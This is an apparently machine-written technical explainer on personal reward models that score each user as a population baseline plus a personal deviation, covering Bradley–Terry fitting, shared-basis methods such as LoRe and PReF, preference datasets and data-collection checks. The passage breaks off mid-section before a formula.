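# Personal reward models that score a user against a population baseline

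## What it means to score a person against the population

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to estimate how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers use reward models to train language models, and the usual kind gives a response the same score for every user. A personal reward model has a different score for each user. Some personal reward models keep the common score as a population baseline and learn only the personal deviation, which is how much a user's score for a response differs from the baseline. Because the baseline already includes whatever people share, a new user might have to supply only a few judgements or a little writing. Studies disagree about whether real people's deviations are large and regular enough to learn this way.

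### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and train it on example questions and answers until it replies to questions. Next they collect comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, without having to explain why, and the developers fit a reward model to many of these choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language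 model close to its starting point during this last stage, because the reward only approximates what people want, and unrestrained training can produce text that scores well but that people don't like.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

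$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability: 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Developers fit the model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. The loss on a single comparison is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen response a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it gave 27%.

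### What one reward does when people disagree

The formula has no term for who made the comparison. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of preference uniformity, meaning that every user has the same probability of preferring A to B. They prove that when users disagree about a pair of responses in the training data, a reward model fitted under this assumption reproduces the vote share for that pair.

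Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and seven choose A. If s is the reward gap r(A) − r(B), the total loss is −7 log σ(s) − 3 log σ(−s), which is lowest where σ(s) = 0.7, at a gap of about 0.85. Li and colleagues describe this result as majority voting, which is slightly loose because the gap still reflects the 70% share. The minority's preference is lost at the next step, when training or selection favours the higher-scoring response. Often it is lost earlier. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), work on preference tuning usually merges annotators' judgements by majority vote or rank aggregation before fitting a model, and a majority vote would treat this 7–3 split as if all ten people had chosen A.

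A pooled prediction fits each member of the minority worse than each member of the majority. If seven of ten people always prefer A and the other three always prefer B, the pooled figure of 70% for A is off by 30 points for each person in the majority and 70 points for each person in the minority. With a nine-to-one split, the errors are 10 and 90 points. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the larger the majority, the worse the pooled prediction fits everybody else.

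Li and colleagues also showed the effect in an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They overwrote ten annotators' choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Trained on the pooled choices, the model wrote longer summaries than it had before. A personalised version, which conditioned the model on a shared list of numbers plus a learned offset for each annotator, wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. They count the empty output as a success, because it is the true optimum for someone who always prefers the shorter text, and no training example had been empty. That is fair for simulated annotators with one trait, but a real person who likes brevity would still want a summary.

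The vote-share result requires that the reward gap for each pair can be set independently. This isn't possible when the same responses appear in many different pairs, because each response gets only one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, the pooled reward then ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from majority vote. For example, if three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to B. But A wins 60% of the time against each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the pooled reward ranks B first. A single reward can therefore contradict the majority, and its ranking of two answers can depend on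 which other answers were in the pool.

The same paper illustrates the practical worry with a hypothetical college-admissions assistant that a company trains on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but badly hurts the students who need it.

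*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares the pooled reward to assuming a single user whose preferences are everybody's average. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% unhappy every time, and giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. An even split is worse still for the reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones. The shared reward scores both replies about the same, so it satisfies neither user.

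A system that knew which side each user was on could please all of them. How much it could gain depends on how much people disagree. Where they agree, it gains nothing, and Barreto and colleagues' analysis implies that a model that distinguishes users may then need more data to match the accuracy of one that doesn't. Li and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to assume uniform preferences on matters such as factuality and safety.

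### Baseline plus deviation

The remedy is to give the reward a place for the user:

$$r_u(x, y) = r_0(x, y) + \delta_u(x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and u is the user. r₀ is the population baseline, and δᵤ is the personal deviation. The Bradley–Terry rule is unchanged except that rᵤ replaces r.

Suppose a prompt has a detailed answer and a short one, and the population baseline favours the detailed answer by 1.0. For a user the system knows nothing about, the predicted probability of preferring the detailed answer is σ(1.0), or 73%. Another user has a deviation of −1.8 on this pair, meaning they favour the detailed answer by 1.8 less than the baseline does, so their gap is 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. The predicted probability falls to σ(−0.8), or 31%, and the system should serve this user the short answer.

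Choosing an answer for a user requires both terms. A user with a milder deviation of −0.5 also likes brevity more than the baseline does, but the terms sum to +0.5, which gives a 62% chance that the user prefers the detailed answer. Ranking by the deviation alone would pick the short answer, because the deviation measures only how the user differs from the baseline, not which answer the user prefers.

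Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the equation in a particularly bare form. A fixed network turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). A matrix V picks out a small set of reward directions from that list, and the user's weights on those directions split into two parts:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^{\top} V (\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

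The weights w̄ are the same for everybody. The weights δᵤ are specific to user u, and multiplying them by V and e gives that user's deviation from the population reward. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves an ordinary population reward model, so the personal part is easy to audit by removing it and counting how many unseen comparisons the model then gets wrong.

A population baseline can be either the average of users' rewards or a single reward fitted to their pooled choices, and the two can disagree. Suppose one user prefers A by 4 and two users prefer B by 1.5 each. The average of their rewards favours A by 0.33, but a single reward fitted to their pooled choices favours B by about 0.2. This is because the first user's gap of 4 appears in the data only as choosing A 98% of the time, and a stronger preference could raise that to at most 100%. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the same contrast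 in general terms between least-squares regression on utilities, which recovers the average utility, and pooled comparisons, which recover the Borda count. Deviations from the two baselines are therefore different quantities, and a study that reports one has to state which baseline it uses.

### Why a deviation may need less data

A reward model built from scratch for one person would have to learn from that person's choices alone that answers should be fluent, relevant and true, before it could learn anything personal. A model that learns only how the person differs from the population doesn't have to relearn those basics. In Barreto and colleagues' design, the developers train a shared set of reward features on data from many raters and then hold those features fixed, so a new user adds only a short list of weights. Finding the weights is logistic regression, a well-understood problem whose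 loss has no false minima. About 30 comparisons from a new user were enough for good predictions in their tests, while the training set for the shared features had 60,829. Their users were simulated, however, and each liked or disliked 13 computable properties of a text, such as its length.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested personalised answers with 28 volunteers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. On 15 further prompts, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to a plain GPT-4o answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging for so little data, but a rewrite that most people happened to like would also have won, so the result doesn't prove that the personal weights caused the preference.

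The baseline also gives the model a default prediction. Eldagla and colleagues add a penalty on the size of a user's deviation from the baseline, which keeps the deviation near zero unless the user's comparisons support a larger one. A user with no data gets the population's prediction, which is usually a sensible guess.

Scoring a person against the population assumes that people differ in ways the shared part can express, and that a few noisy choices are enough to reveal those differences. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from the personal terms on PRISM and Community Alignment, two comparison datasets that record who made each choice. On Community Alignment, deleting the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A broken estimator is unlikely to explain this, because the same method readily recovered personal directions planted in synthetic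 data. It could still have missed preferences that were weaker or had a different shape.

### Three ways to form the difference

Shared-basis models, such as the one Eldagla and colleagues use, learn a few reward directions from all users and give each user personal weights on them. When a user has left writing but no comparisons, researchers can use a log-ratio instead. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) scores text by how much more probable it is under a language model tuned on the user's writing than under a generic one. Other people's data can also supply the contrast directly, as negative examples. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that treat responses from distant users this way.

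The baseline depends on the approach. Methods with a shared basis use the pooled judgements of many raters. Methods with a log-ratio use a generic language model, which reflects what text is likely and only indirectly what people like. Methods with negative examples use whichever other users the researchers picked.

### The name "contrastive reward"

"Contrastive reward" is a natural name for the difference rᵤ − r₀. No single paper is the recognized source of the term in this sense, and it also has other established meanings.

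Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, introduced contrastive rewards as a correction for noisy reward models. For each prompt they sample several responses from the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning, score them with the ordinary reward model, and subtract the mean of those scores from the score of every new response:

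$$r^{\mathrm{RL}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(x, y_j^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

These methods subtract the mean reward of other responses to the same prompt, not a baseline drawn from other people. That mean is constant for a given prompt, so subtracting it never changes which of two responses ranks higher. During training, it stabilizes the learning signal and reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. A population baseline varies from response to response, so subtracting it can reverse a ranking, as it does for the user with a deviation of −0.5.

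"Contrastive" is also the name of a family of training losses. Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed by comparing two or more examples. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss fits that definition, although it isn't personalized. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) adds another contrastive term to reward-model training, which pulls together the model's internal representations of the same sentence and pushes apart those of different sentences.

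*PrLM* (2025) comes closer to personalisation by training its reward model to score answers written with the user's profile higher than answers written without it. But the trained model takes only the query and the answer as input, so it rates how personalised an answer looks and would give the same rating no matter who asked.

Some work on differences between people does not use the phrase "contrastive reward". The method in *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) selects representative other users, extracts how the user differs from them, and gives those differences to the language model as context. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) compares users numerically, using the embeddings of users who engaged with similar items. Both papers put the contrast into the description of the user and do not change the reward, so a search for the phrase would find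 the work by Shen and colleagues but could easily miss these two.

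## Collecting comparisons that show how people differ

A model can learn how a person deviates from the population baseline only from data that records who made each choice. Ordinary preference data lists a prompt, two responses and the chosen response. Barreto and colleagues add a rater identifier to each row. The identifier can be an arbitrary number that does not reveal who the person is, and whoever collected the choices already knew which rater made each one.

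Identifiers matter when developers train the shared features, before a new user arrives. Barreto and colleagues trained one reward model with identifiers and one without, then fitted each to ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users. The model trained with identifiers ordered 70.5% of unseen pairs correctly. The other ordered 62.9% correctly, about the same as the 62.6% it scored without fitting to the user. Their explanation is that features learned from pooled choices don't capture how people vary.

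Developers also need several people to judge the same responses. If one user judged answers about cooking and another judged answers about politics, a difference between their choices could come from the topics. Developers can still fit a shared basis to such data, because the reward directions apply to every prompt, but they can't count how often the two users disagree.

Each person also has to supply enough comparisons. In the same simulations, accuracy for new users was 55% after one comparison, 71% after ten and 79% after 90. Many combinations of a simulated user's 13 likes and dislikes can explain the same few choices.

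People must also disagree about the responses being compared. Nearly everyone picks a harmless answer over a harmful one, so a dataset full of such pairs mostly shows what people have in common. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) collects answers to each prompt from eight strong language models, so that a choice depends more on taste than on quality. Users in its simulated population disagreed more on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where".

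### More raters, or more comparisons from each

A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to choose between recruiting more raters and asking each one for more comparisons. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice by asking how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any one model, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

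$$\left|L_{\text{population}} - L_{\text{training}}\right| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

W is the variance within raters, or how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons. B is the variance between raters, or how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only W is divided by n. Extra comparisons from the same raters average out the luck of which pairs they saw, but they provide no information about people outside the group. So the bound levels off as n grows, but falls to zero at a rate of about 1/√m as m grows.

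Some made-up variances show the size of the effect. Take W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same 100 raters barely helps, no matter how many are added. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always smallest when each rater makes only one.

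Taken literally, that would be bad advice for a personal reward model. The bound describes how well the training loss represents the population, not how accurately a system can fit one person's weights, and a single choice can't determine several weights. To apply the theory to a model that adapts, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the user's weights as part of each prediction and draw a separate set of that user's comparisons for it. Each rater therefore has to supply at least enough comparisons to fit their own weights. A more sensible plan is to decide how many comparisons that takes, perhaps a few dozen based on the paper's simulations, and then use the rest of the budget to add more people.

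Their experiments don't test the trade-off directly. Accuracy for new users improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100, but the team lengthened training in proportion to keep the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the total number of judgements also grew fivefold.

The bound also assumes that the raters come from the same population as the eventual users. When Barreto and colleagues drew the two groups from populations with different tastes, accuracy fell much more for the ordinary model than for the personal one, though it fell for both. Adapting to each user seems to make up for some of the bias in the pool of raters, at least in simulation.

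A second bound covers the model that developers choose after searching many candidates. It includes a penalty for the size of the candidate set, which is larger when the candidates can distinguish users. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of that size, so it is often tolerable. But because of it, a model that distinguishes users may need more data than one that doesn't when all the users agree.

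### Whether the raters differ in enough directions

Recruiting thousands of raters won't help if they all want the same things. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how users must differ. Users share a basis of features, and each user's reward for a response is λ·φ, the sum of the response's feature values φ weighted by the user's weights λ. The system has to learn both the features and the weights. Kang measures failure by regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends its own top-ranked response instead of the user's true favourite. The goal is for total regret to stop growing, however long the system runs.

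Suppose responses vary in detail and warmth, and every user weights the two equally, with λ = (1, 1). Response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while response B scores 1 for detail and 3 for warmth, so every user gives both a reward of 4. If the system learns the wrong features and scores both responses 2 for detail and 2 for warmth, it still predicts every choice as well as it would with the true features.

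Now consider a new user who likes detail and dislikes warmth, so λ = (1, −1). This user's true rewards are 2 for A and −2 for B, so they choose A 98% of the time. But the learned features are identical for A and B, so no weights can separate them, and the system will predict 50% no matter how many comparisons the user supplies.

The error went unnoticed because nobody in the training data had weights that would expose it. Let g be the difference between the learned and true features of a response. It changes a user's reward by λ·g, and the average squared change over all users is

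$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(\lambda_u \cdot g)^2\big] = g^{\top} G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\lambda_u \lambda_u^{\top}\big]$$

For response A, g = (−1, 1). When every user has weights of (1, 1), the average is 0. If half of the users had weights of (1, −1) instead, the average would be 2, and the error would show up in their choices. When G has full rank, the users' weights span every direction, so every error in the features changes at least one user's rewards.

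Kang proves that full rank is enough, but the exact condition is weaker because errors that never lead to a worse recommendation don't matter. The condition applies only to wrong models that have nearly the right user weights but still reduce users' reward by a meaningful amount. Across all such models, the average above, taken over responses as well as users, must be bounded away from zero.

The condition is sufficient because, when it holds, every harmful wrong model predicts people's choices measurably worse than the true model does. The probability of ending up with such a model then falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. A simple learner that refits after each round and samples responses according to its latest estimate has bounded total regret. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only as log(1/ε).

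To show that the condition is necessary, Kang supposes it fails. There are then two possible truths that give almost the same choice probabilities but different best responses in a fixed share of cases. A learner can't tell them apart quickly, so in at least one of them its total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This result applies to learners that sample responses with probabilities within a constant factor of the original language model's.

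The necessity result says that regret keeps growing when the diversity condition fails, but the condition can't fail under the paper's own assumptions. Both theorems assume a fixed, finite set of users, a closed and bounded set of possible models, and a minimum margin between each user's favourite response and the runner-up. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves that, under these assumptions, every harmful wrong model already predicts choices measurably worse than the truth. Another theorem in the appendix proves that this gap in prediction is equivalent to the diversity condition, so the condition always holds.

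The detail-and-warmth example suggests why. Features that confuse detail with warmth still work for users who weight the two alike, but they fail a new user who weights them differently, and the theorems don't cover new users. Kang's simulations don't show that diversity is necessary either, because none of the runs used users who were too alike. They used ten users with diverse weights, and total regret grew by less than 1% in the second half of each 400,000-round run. The practical advice to recruit people whose weights span whatever future users will care about is still sound, but it rests on the linear algebra and not on the claim that diversity is necessary.

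### PRISM, Community Alignment and PersonalLLM

PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices made by real people. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who gave feedback on responses to value-laden prompts. Its main weakness for learning how individuals deviate from the population is the small amount of data per person. In the version that Eldagla and colleagues used, 1,029 users had a median of 15 held-out pairs each, and nobody had more than 32. With 15 pairs, one user's held-out accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only averages over many users are very informative.

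Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries, and some of them made many more comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues kept the English data, dropped users with fewer than 50 usable pairs, and sampled 200 of the rest, who had a median of 225 pairs. Only 941 users had at least 100 pairs, and only 37 of the 200 sampled had at least 250. People who label that much may also differ from ordinary users. Neither dataset showed a reliable personal gain. Too few comparisons per person is a plausible explanation for PRISM, but a weaker one for Community Alignment because its users made more comparisons.

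PersonalLLM replaces people with simulated users, so it can supply as many users and as many comparisons as a researcher wants. Zollo and colleagues drew 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing collections and gathered eight responses to each, which makes 28 possible pairs per prompt. Ten existing reward models then scored every response. A simulated user is a weighted average of those ten scores:

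$$R_u(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\, \mathrm{RM}_b(x, y)$$

Each user's weights on the ten reward models are positive, sum to one, and are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α sets how much users differ. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the users cluster into ten types. When α is large, every user's weights are close to equal, so the users agree.

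Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated users from PersonalLLM with 1,000 created by persona prompting, in which a model judges responses as a described person would. Among the PersonalLLM users, one response won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% among the personas. At least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts for the PersonalLLM users and about 30% for the personas.

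That makes PersonalLLM a more varied testbed than persona prompting, but Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. Their simulated users differ from people in ways that favour some methods. Every user is an exact weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, so a shared basis with ten directions can represent the whole population perfectly, which isn't guaranteed for real people. And if all ten reward models score A above B, every simulated user prefers A. Barreto and colleagues point out that reward models of this kind already average over many people's judgements, which probably removes some of the disagreement that a personal model is supposed to learn.

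### One pool of responses for everybody

Researchers who simulate users can easily create a task that seems to require personalization but doesn't. For example, they might invent a formal user and a casual user and write separate responses for each. The formal user chooses between a formal answer and a plain one, and the casual user chooses between a casual answer and a plain one. The rule "prefer whichever answer isn't plain" gets every pair right for both users, yet it is a single global reward that uses no information about the user.

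Eldagla and colleagues identify this trap and avoid it with a shared response pool. They defined ten concepts and had a language model write a response at the high end and the low end of each concept for each of 60 prompts, which gave 20 responses per prompt and 1,200 in all. All 60 simulated users judged pairs from this pool. The formal user and the casual user therefore both have to choose between the formal answer and the casual one, and because they choose differently, a single score can't match both choices.

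The design produced disagreement as intended, with at least two users holding opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction fitted to all users ordered 52.2% of held-out pairs correctly, barely better than chance, while directions fitted to each user ordered 91.1% correctly. With a shared pool, adding users also requires no new responses.

The same response appears in many pairs, so a random split of the pairs would put identical responses in both the training and test sets, and a model could memorise which responses tend to win. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole prompts, along with every response to them.

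They also found that users with different descriptions may be nearly identical to the model. An earlier set of eleven concepts had an effective rank of only about 3.5, meaning it contained roughly three and a half independent directions. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so two personas built from those concepts would have been effectively the same user. This is the diversity problem from the detail-and-warmth example, and a researcher can detect it by measuring the angles between users' reward directions before generating any labels.

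### Checks before fitting a model

The raw rate at which users disagree about the same pair is a misleading measure of how much their preferences differ. If two people have identical preferences and each chooses A over B with probability 0.7, they will still make different choices 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so a dataset could have 42% disagreement without any personal deviations.

Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate real differences between people from inconsistency in their answers. Someone who chooses A with probability 0.7 will contradict their earlier choice 42% of the time, provided that they don't remember it. Personal deviations show up only when users disagree with each other more often than they disagree with themselves. So it's worth repeating a sample of pairs for each user, some time later and with the two responses in the opposite order. The repeats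 also help estimate the highest held-out accuracy a model can reach. On pairs where a person chooses one response with probability 0.7, no model can predict more than 70% of their choices on average.

If disagreement is rare, developers can keep only the contested pairs. Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten reward models as stand-ins for users and dropped every pair on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. This concentrates the data on cases where personalisation could help. But they also filtered the test set, and a shared reward does worse on contested pairs than on the ordinary mix of questions, so their results overstate the advantage users would notice from a personal model.

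The last check is for formatting differences between chosen and rejected texts. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for LoRe, a shared-basis method, stored rejected responses as lists, which left brackets and quotation marks around them. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected response. The brackets affected every pair, so reading a few pairs exactly as the model receives them would reveal that fault. Only about 1% of turns lacked a rejected response, so a program should search the whole dataset for them.

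Testing whether a trivial rule predicts the chosen response can reveal subtler differences. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count alone predicted the choice in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment. A much higher figure would have needed an explanation. A length effect can reflect a real preference for longer answers, whereas people don't choose an answer because it lacks a stray bracket.

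## Fitting the population baseline and each person's deviation

Before fitting, a developer has to choose a population baseline to measure each person against. It can be the score from an existing reward model, the score from a new model fitted to everybody's comparisons, or the part that all users' weights have in common. The choice changes the size of every deviation and can turn an apparent gain from personalisation into a loss.

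### Three baselines for the same people

Suppose two users compare responses A and B. The reward gap, A minus B, is +4 for the first user and −1 for the second, so the mean gap is 1.5. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives a different baseline because, as Barreto and colleagues note, it averages the users' probabilities of preferring A rather than their rewards. The first user picks A 98% of the time, and the second picks it 27% of the time. If both make the same number of comparisons, A wins 62.5% of them, which gives a pooled gap of 0.51.

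The two users' deviations are +2.5 and −2.5 from the mean, or +3.49 and −1.51 from the pooled fit. Either pair gives the right personal gaps when added to its own baseline, but adding a deviation to the other baseline gives bad predictions. For example, adding the second user's −2.5 to the pooled gap of 0.51 gives −1.99, which means a 12% chance of choosing A instead of the true 27%.

An existing reward model is the easiest baseline to set up because it needs no fitting. It usually consists of a large language model and a final layer, the reward head, that converts the language model's last internal numbers into one score. The head reflects the preferences of whoever labelled its training data, so a user's deviation from it combines how the current users as a group differ from those labellers with how that user differs from the group. If the head gives A a gap of 0.2, the two users deviate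 from it by +3.8 and −1.2. Both deviations include a shift of +1.3, which is the distance from the head's gap to the users' mean. A new shared model could learn that shift without data identifying individual users.

How the baseline is fitted can change whether a personal model appears to improve on it. On one split of Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues measured held-out accuracies of 63.6% for a pretrained head, 64.9% for a single direction fitted by logistic regression to the pooled choices, and 70.5% for the shared part of their own model's weights. All three are single directions applied to the same embeddings, so their accuracies differ only because of how they were fitted. A personal model with 68% accuracy would beat the pretrained head by 4.4 points but lose to the shared part by 2.5.

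Extracting a pretrained head can also go wrong. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for LoRe loaded the reward model without its trained head, then used one column of the last remaining linear layer's weight matrix as the reward direction. Multiplying the extracted direction by a few embeddings and comparing the results with the full reward model's scores would expose this mistake in minutes.

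A pooled baseline should also start from the same point as the personal model and be as free to change during training. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* does this by training its ordinary reward model with the same network and settings as its personal model, but with one output instead of several.

### The shared basis, step by step

The idea of a shared basis comes from recommender systems. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where each cell holds that user's reward for that item. Most cells are empty. If tastes vary in only a few ways, the table is approximately the product of two much thinner tables, one with a few weights per user and the other with a few scores per item. The known cells can then determine the missing ones.

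Language models complicate this because the items are texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are about 10¹⁸ possible texts of four tokens. A developer can't store scores for all of them, so a function has to compute the scores from the text. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed this arrangement theoretically, with one representation for everybody and a short vector of weights for each person. Their guarantees assume that the users' weight vectors together span every direction of the representation.

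The simplest version works as follows.

1. A frozen network converts the prompt x and response y into a list of D numbers, the embedding e(x, y). Bose and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both use embeddings from a Skywork reward model, with D = 4,096. The network processes each response once, and the developer saves the result.
2. A matrix V with D rows and K columns converts the embedding into K scores. Each column is a reward direction.
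3. User u has K weights, wᵤ, and the user's reward is the weighted sum of the K scores.
4. For each comparison, the developer subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, giving a difference Δ. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability of the user's actual choice:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u, \qquad P_u(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma\big(\Delta^{\top} V w_u\big)$$

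Fitting means finding the V and the weights that minimise −log of this probability across all the comparisons.

Suppose K = 2, and the chosen response scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one on the first direction and 0.5 lower on the second. For a user with weights (1, 1), the gap is 0.3, the predicted probability is 57% and the loss is 0.55. For a user with weights (1, 3), the gap is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, the probability is 33% and the loss is 1.10. If the second user made this choice, a training step raises their weight on the first direction and lowers it on the second, in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5. The same step moves both columns of V towards Δ, the second three times as far because the user's weight on it is three times as large.

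With 1,000 users, a separate direction for each would require 4,096,000 numbers. A shared basis with eight columns requires 32,768 for V and 8,000 for the users' weights, about a hundredth as many in total, but it is harder to fit. Finding the weights with V fixed is ordinary logistic regression, and so is finding V with the weights fixed. When both change at once, the reward depends on their product, and training can end at different solutions from different starting points.

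### Training the network along with the weights

A frozen embedding limits a personal model to distinctions that the original network already makes. To avoid this, Barreto and colleagues replace the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a language model of about two billion parameters, with one that outputs d reward features. They then train the whole network together with a vector of d weights for each rater, and call the result a reward-feature model.

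If d is too small, the model can't fit some tastes, but if the network and d are both too large, the model can become a collection of separate reward models, one per rater, with features that may be useless for anyone else. Thirteen properties determined every choice in the simulations, but accuracy held steady across different mixes of tastes only when the model learned at least 32 features. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a developer can also add hand-written ones for agreed goals such as safety or factuality.

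The loss printed in the paper omits the logistic function. It takes the logarithm of the reward gap itself, which is undefined when the gap is negative. The rest of the derivation shows that the intended loss is the usual −log σ(gap).

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* calls its method PReF. PReF also trains a network with several outputs, called base reward functions, and gives each user a weight on each one. It uses six or eight outputs and a much smaller network, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Its main contribution to fitting is a way to choose the starting point:

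1. Build a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Enter 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for approximating a table by the product of two thinner ones. This gives initial weights for every user and initial scores for every pair.
3. Train the network to reproduce the pair scores, using squared error.
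4. Train the network and the user weights together on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with a penalty on the squared size of the user weights.

The second step helps because training starts from the main disagreement between users instead of from random numbers. Suppose two users judge three pairs and always disagree. If +1 and −1 stand for the two choices, their rows are (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). SVD reproduces both rows from a single set of pair scores proportional to (1, 1, −1), with equal and opposite weights for the users. The real table contains single noisy choices where the method would ideally have probabilities, so the result is only a rough start. In tests with ten random seeds, results varied much more when the user weights started at random, especially for new users.

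The table also shows how many base functions to use. SVD ranks its components by size. On the PRISM-based data, the sizes levelled off at about six components, and using more than six base functions brought little improvement. That test used 40 comparisons per new user. With fewer comparisons, fewer functions might work better, since each one adds a weight to estimate.

SVD needs different users to judge the same pairs. In the original PRISM data they don't, so each pair's column in the table would have only one entry. PReF used a language model to imitate 50 PRISM participants for each pair, which produced about 110,000 simulated choices and filled about 3% of the table. Methods that fit a linear basis to frozen embeddings don't need this step, because they can learn from responses with similar embeddings even if no two users saw the same one. Bose et al. and Eldagla et al. could therefore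 use PRISM's real choices.

PReF's penalty alone can't determine the scale of the user weights or the base functions, because halving every user weight and doubling every base function leaves all predictions the same but cuts the penalty to a quarter. In practice, training lasts only 500 or 1,000 steps, which limits how far the scales can drift, and the penalty made results more consistent in the paper's tests.

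The penalty also pulls the weights of users with little data towards zero, where every prediction is 50%. This is a poor default for a personal model because most people agree about a lot. A developer can instead average the training users' weights and penalise each user's distance from that average. The average weights define a population baseline equal to the mean of the users' rewards. The same calculation works for a reward-feature model.

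### Weights that sum to one

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, uses the frozen embedding and linear basis from the four steps above, but requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to one. Each user's reward is therefore a weighted average of the basis rewards. Bose and colleagues choose the number of basis rewards by cross-validation, trying values from 2 to 50. They also describe versions that put a small neural network on top of the embedding or adjust the earlier layers, but their experiments use the linear version.

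LoRe averages the loss within each user first and then adds up the users:

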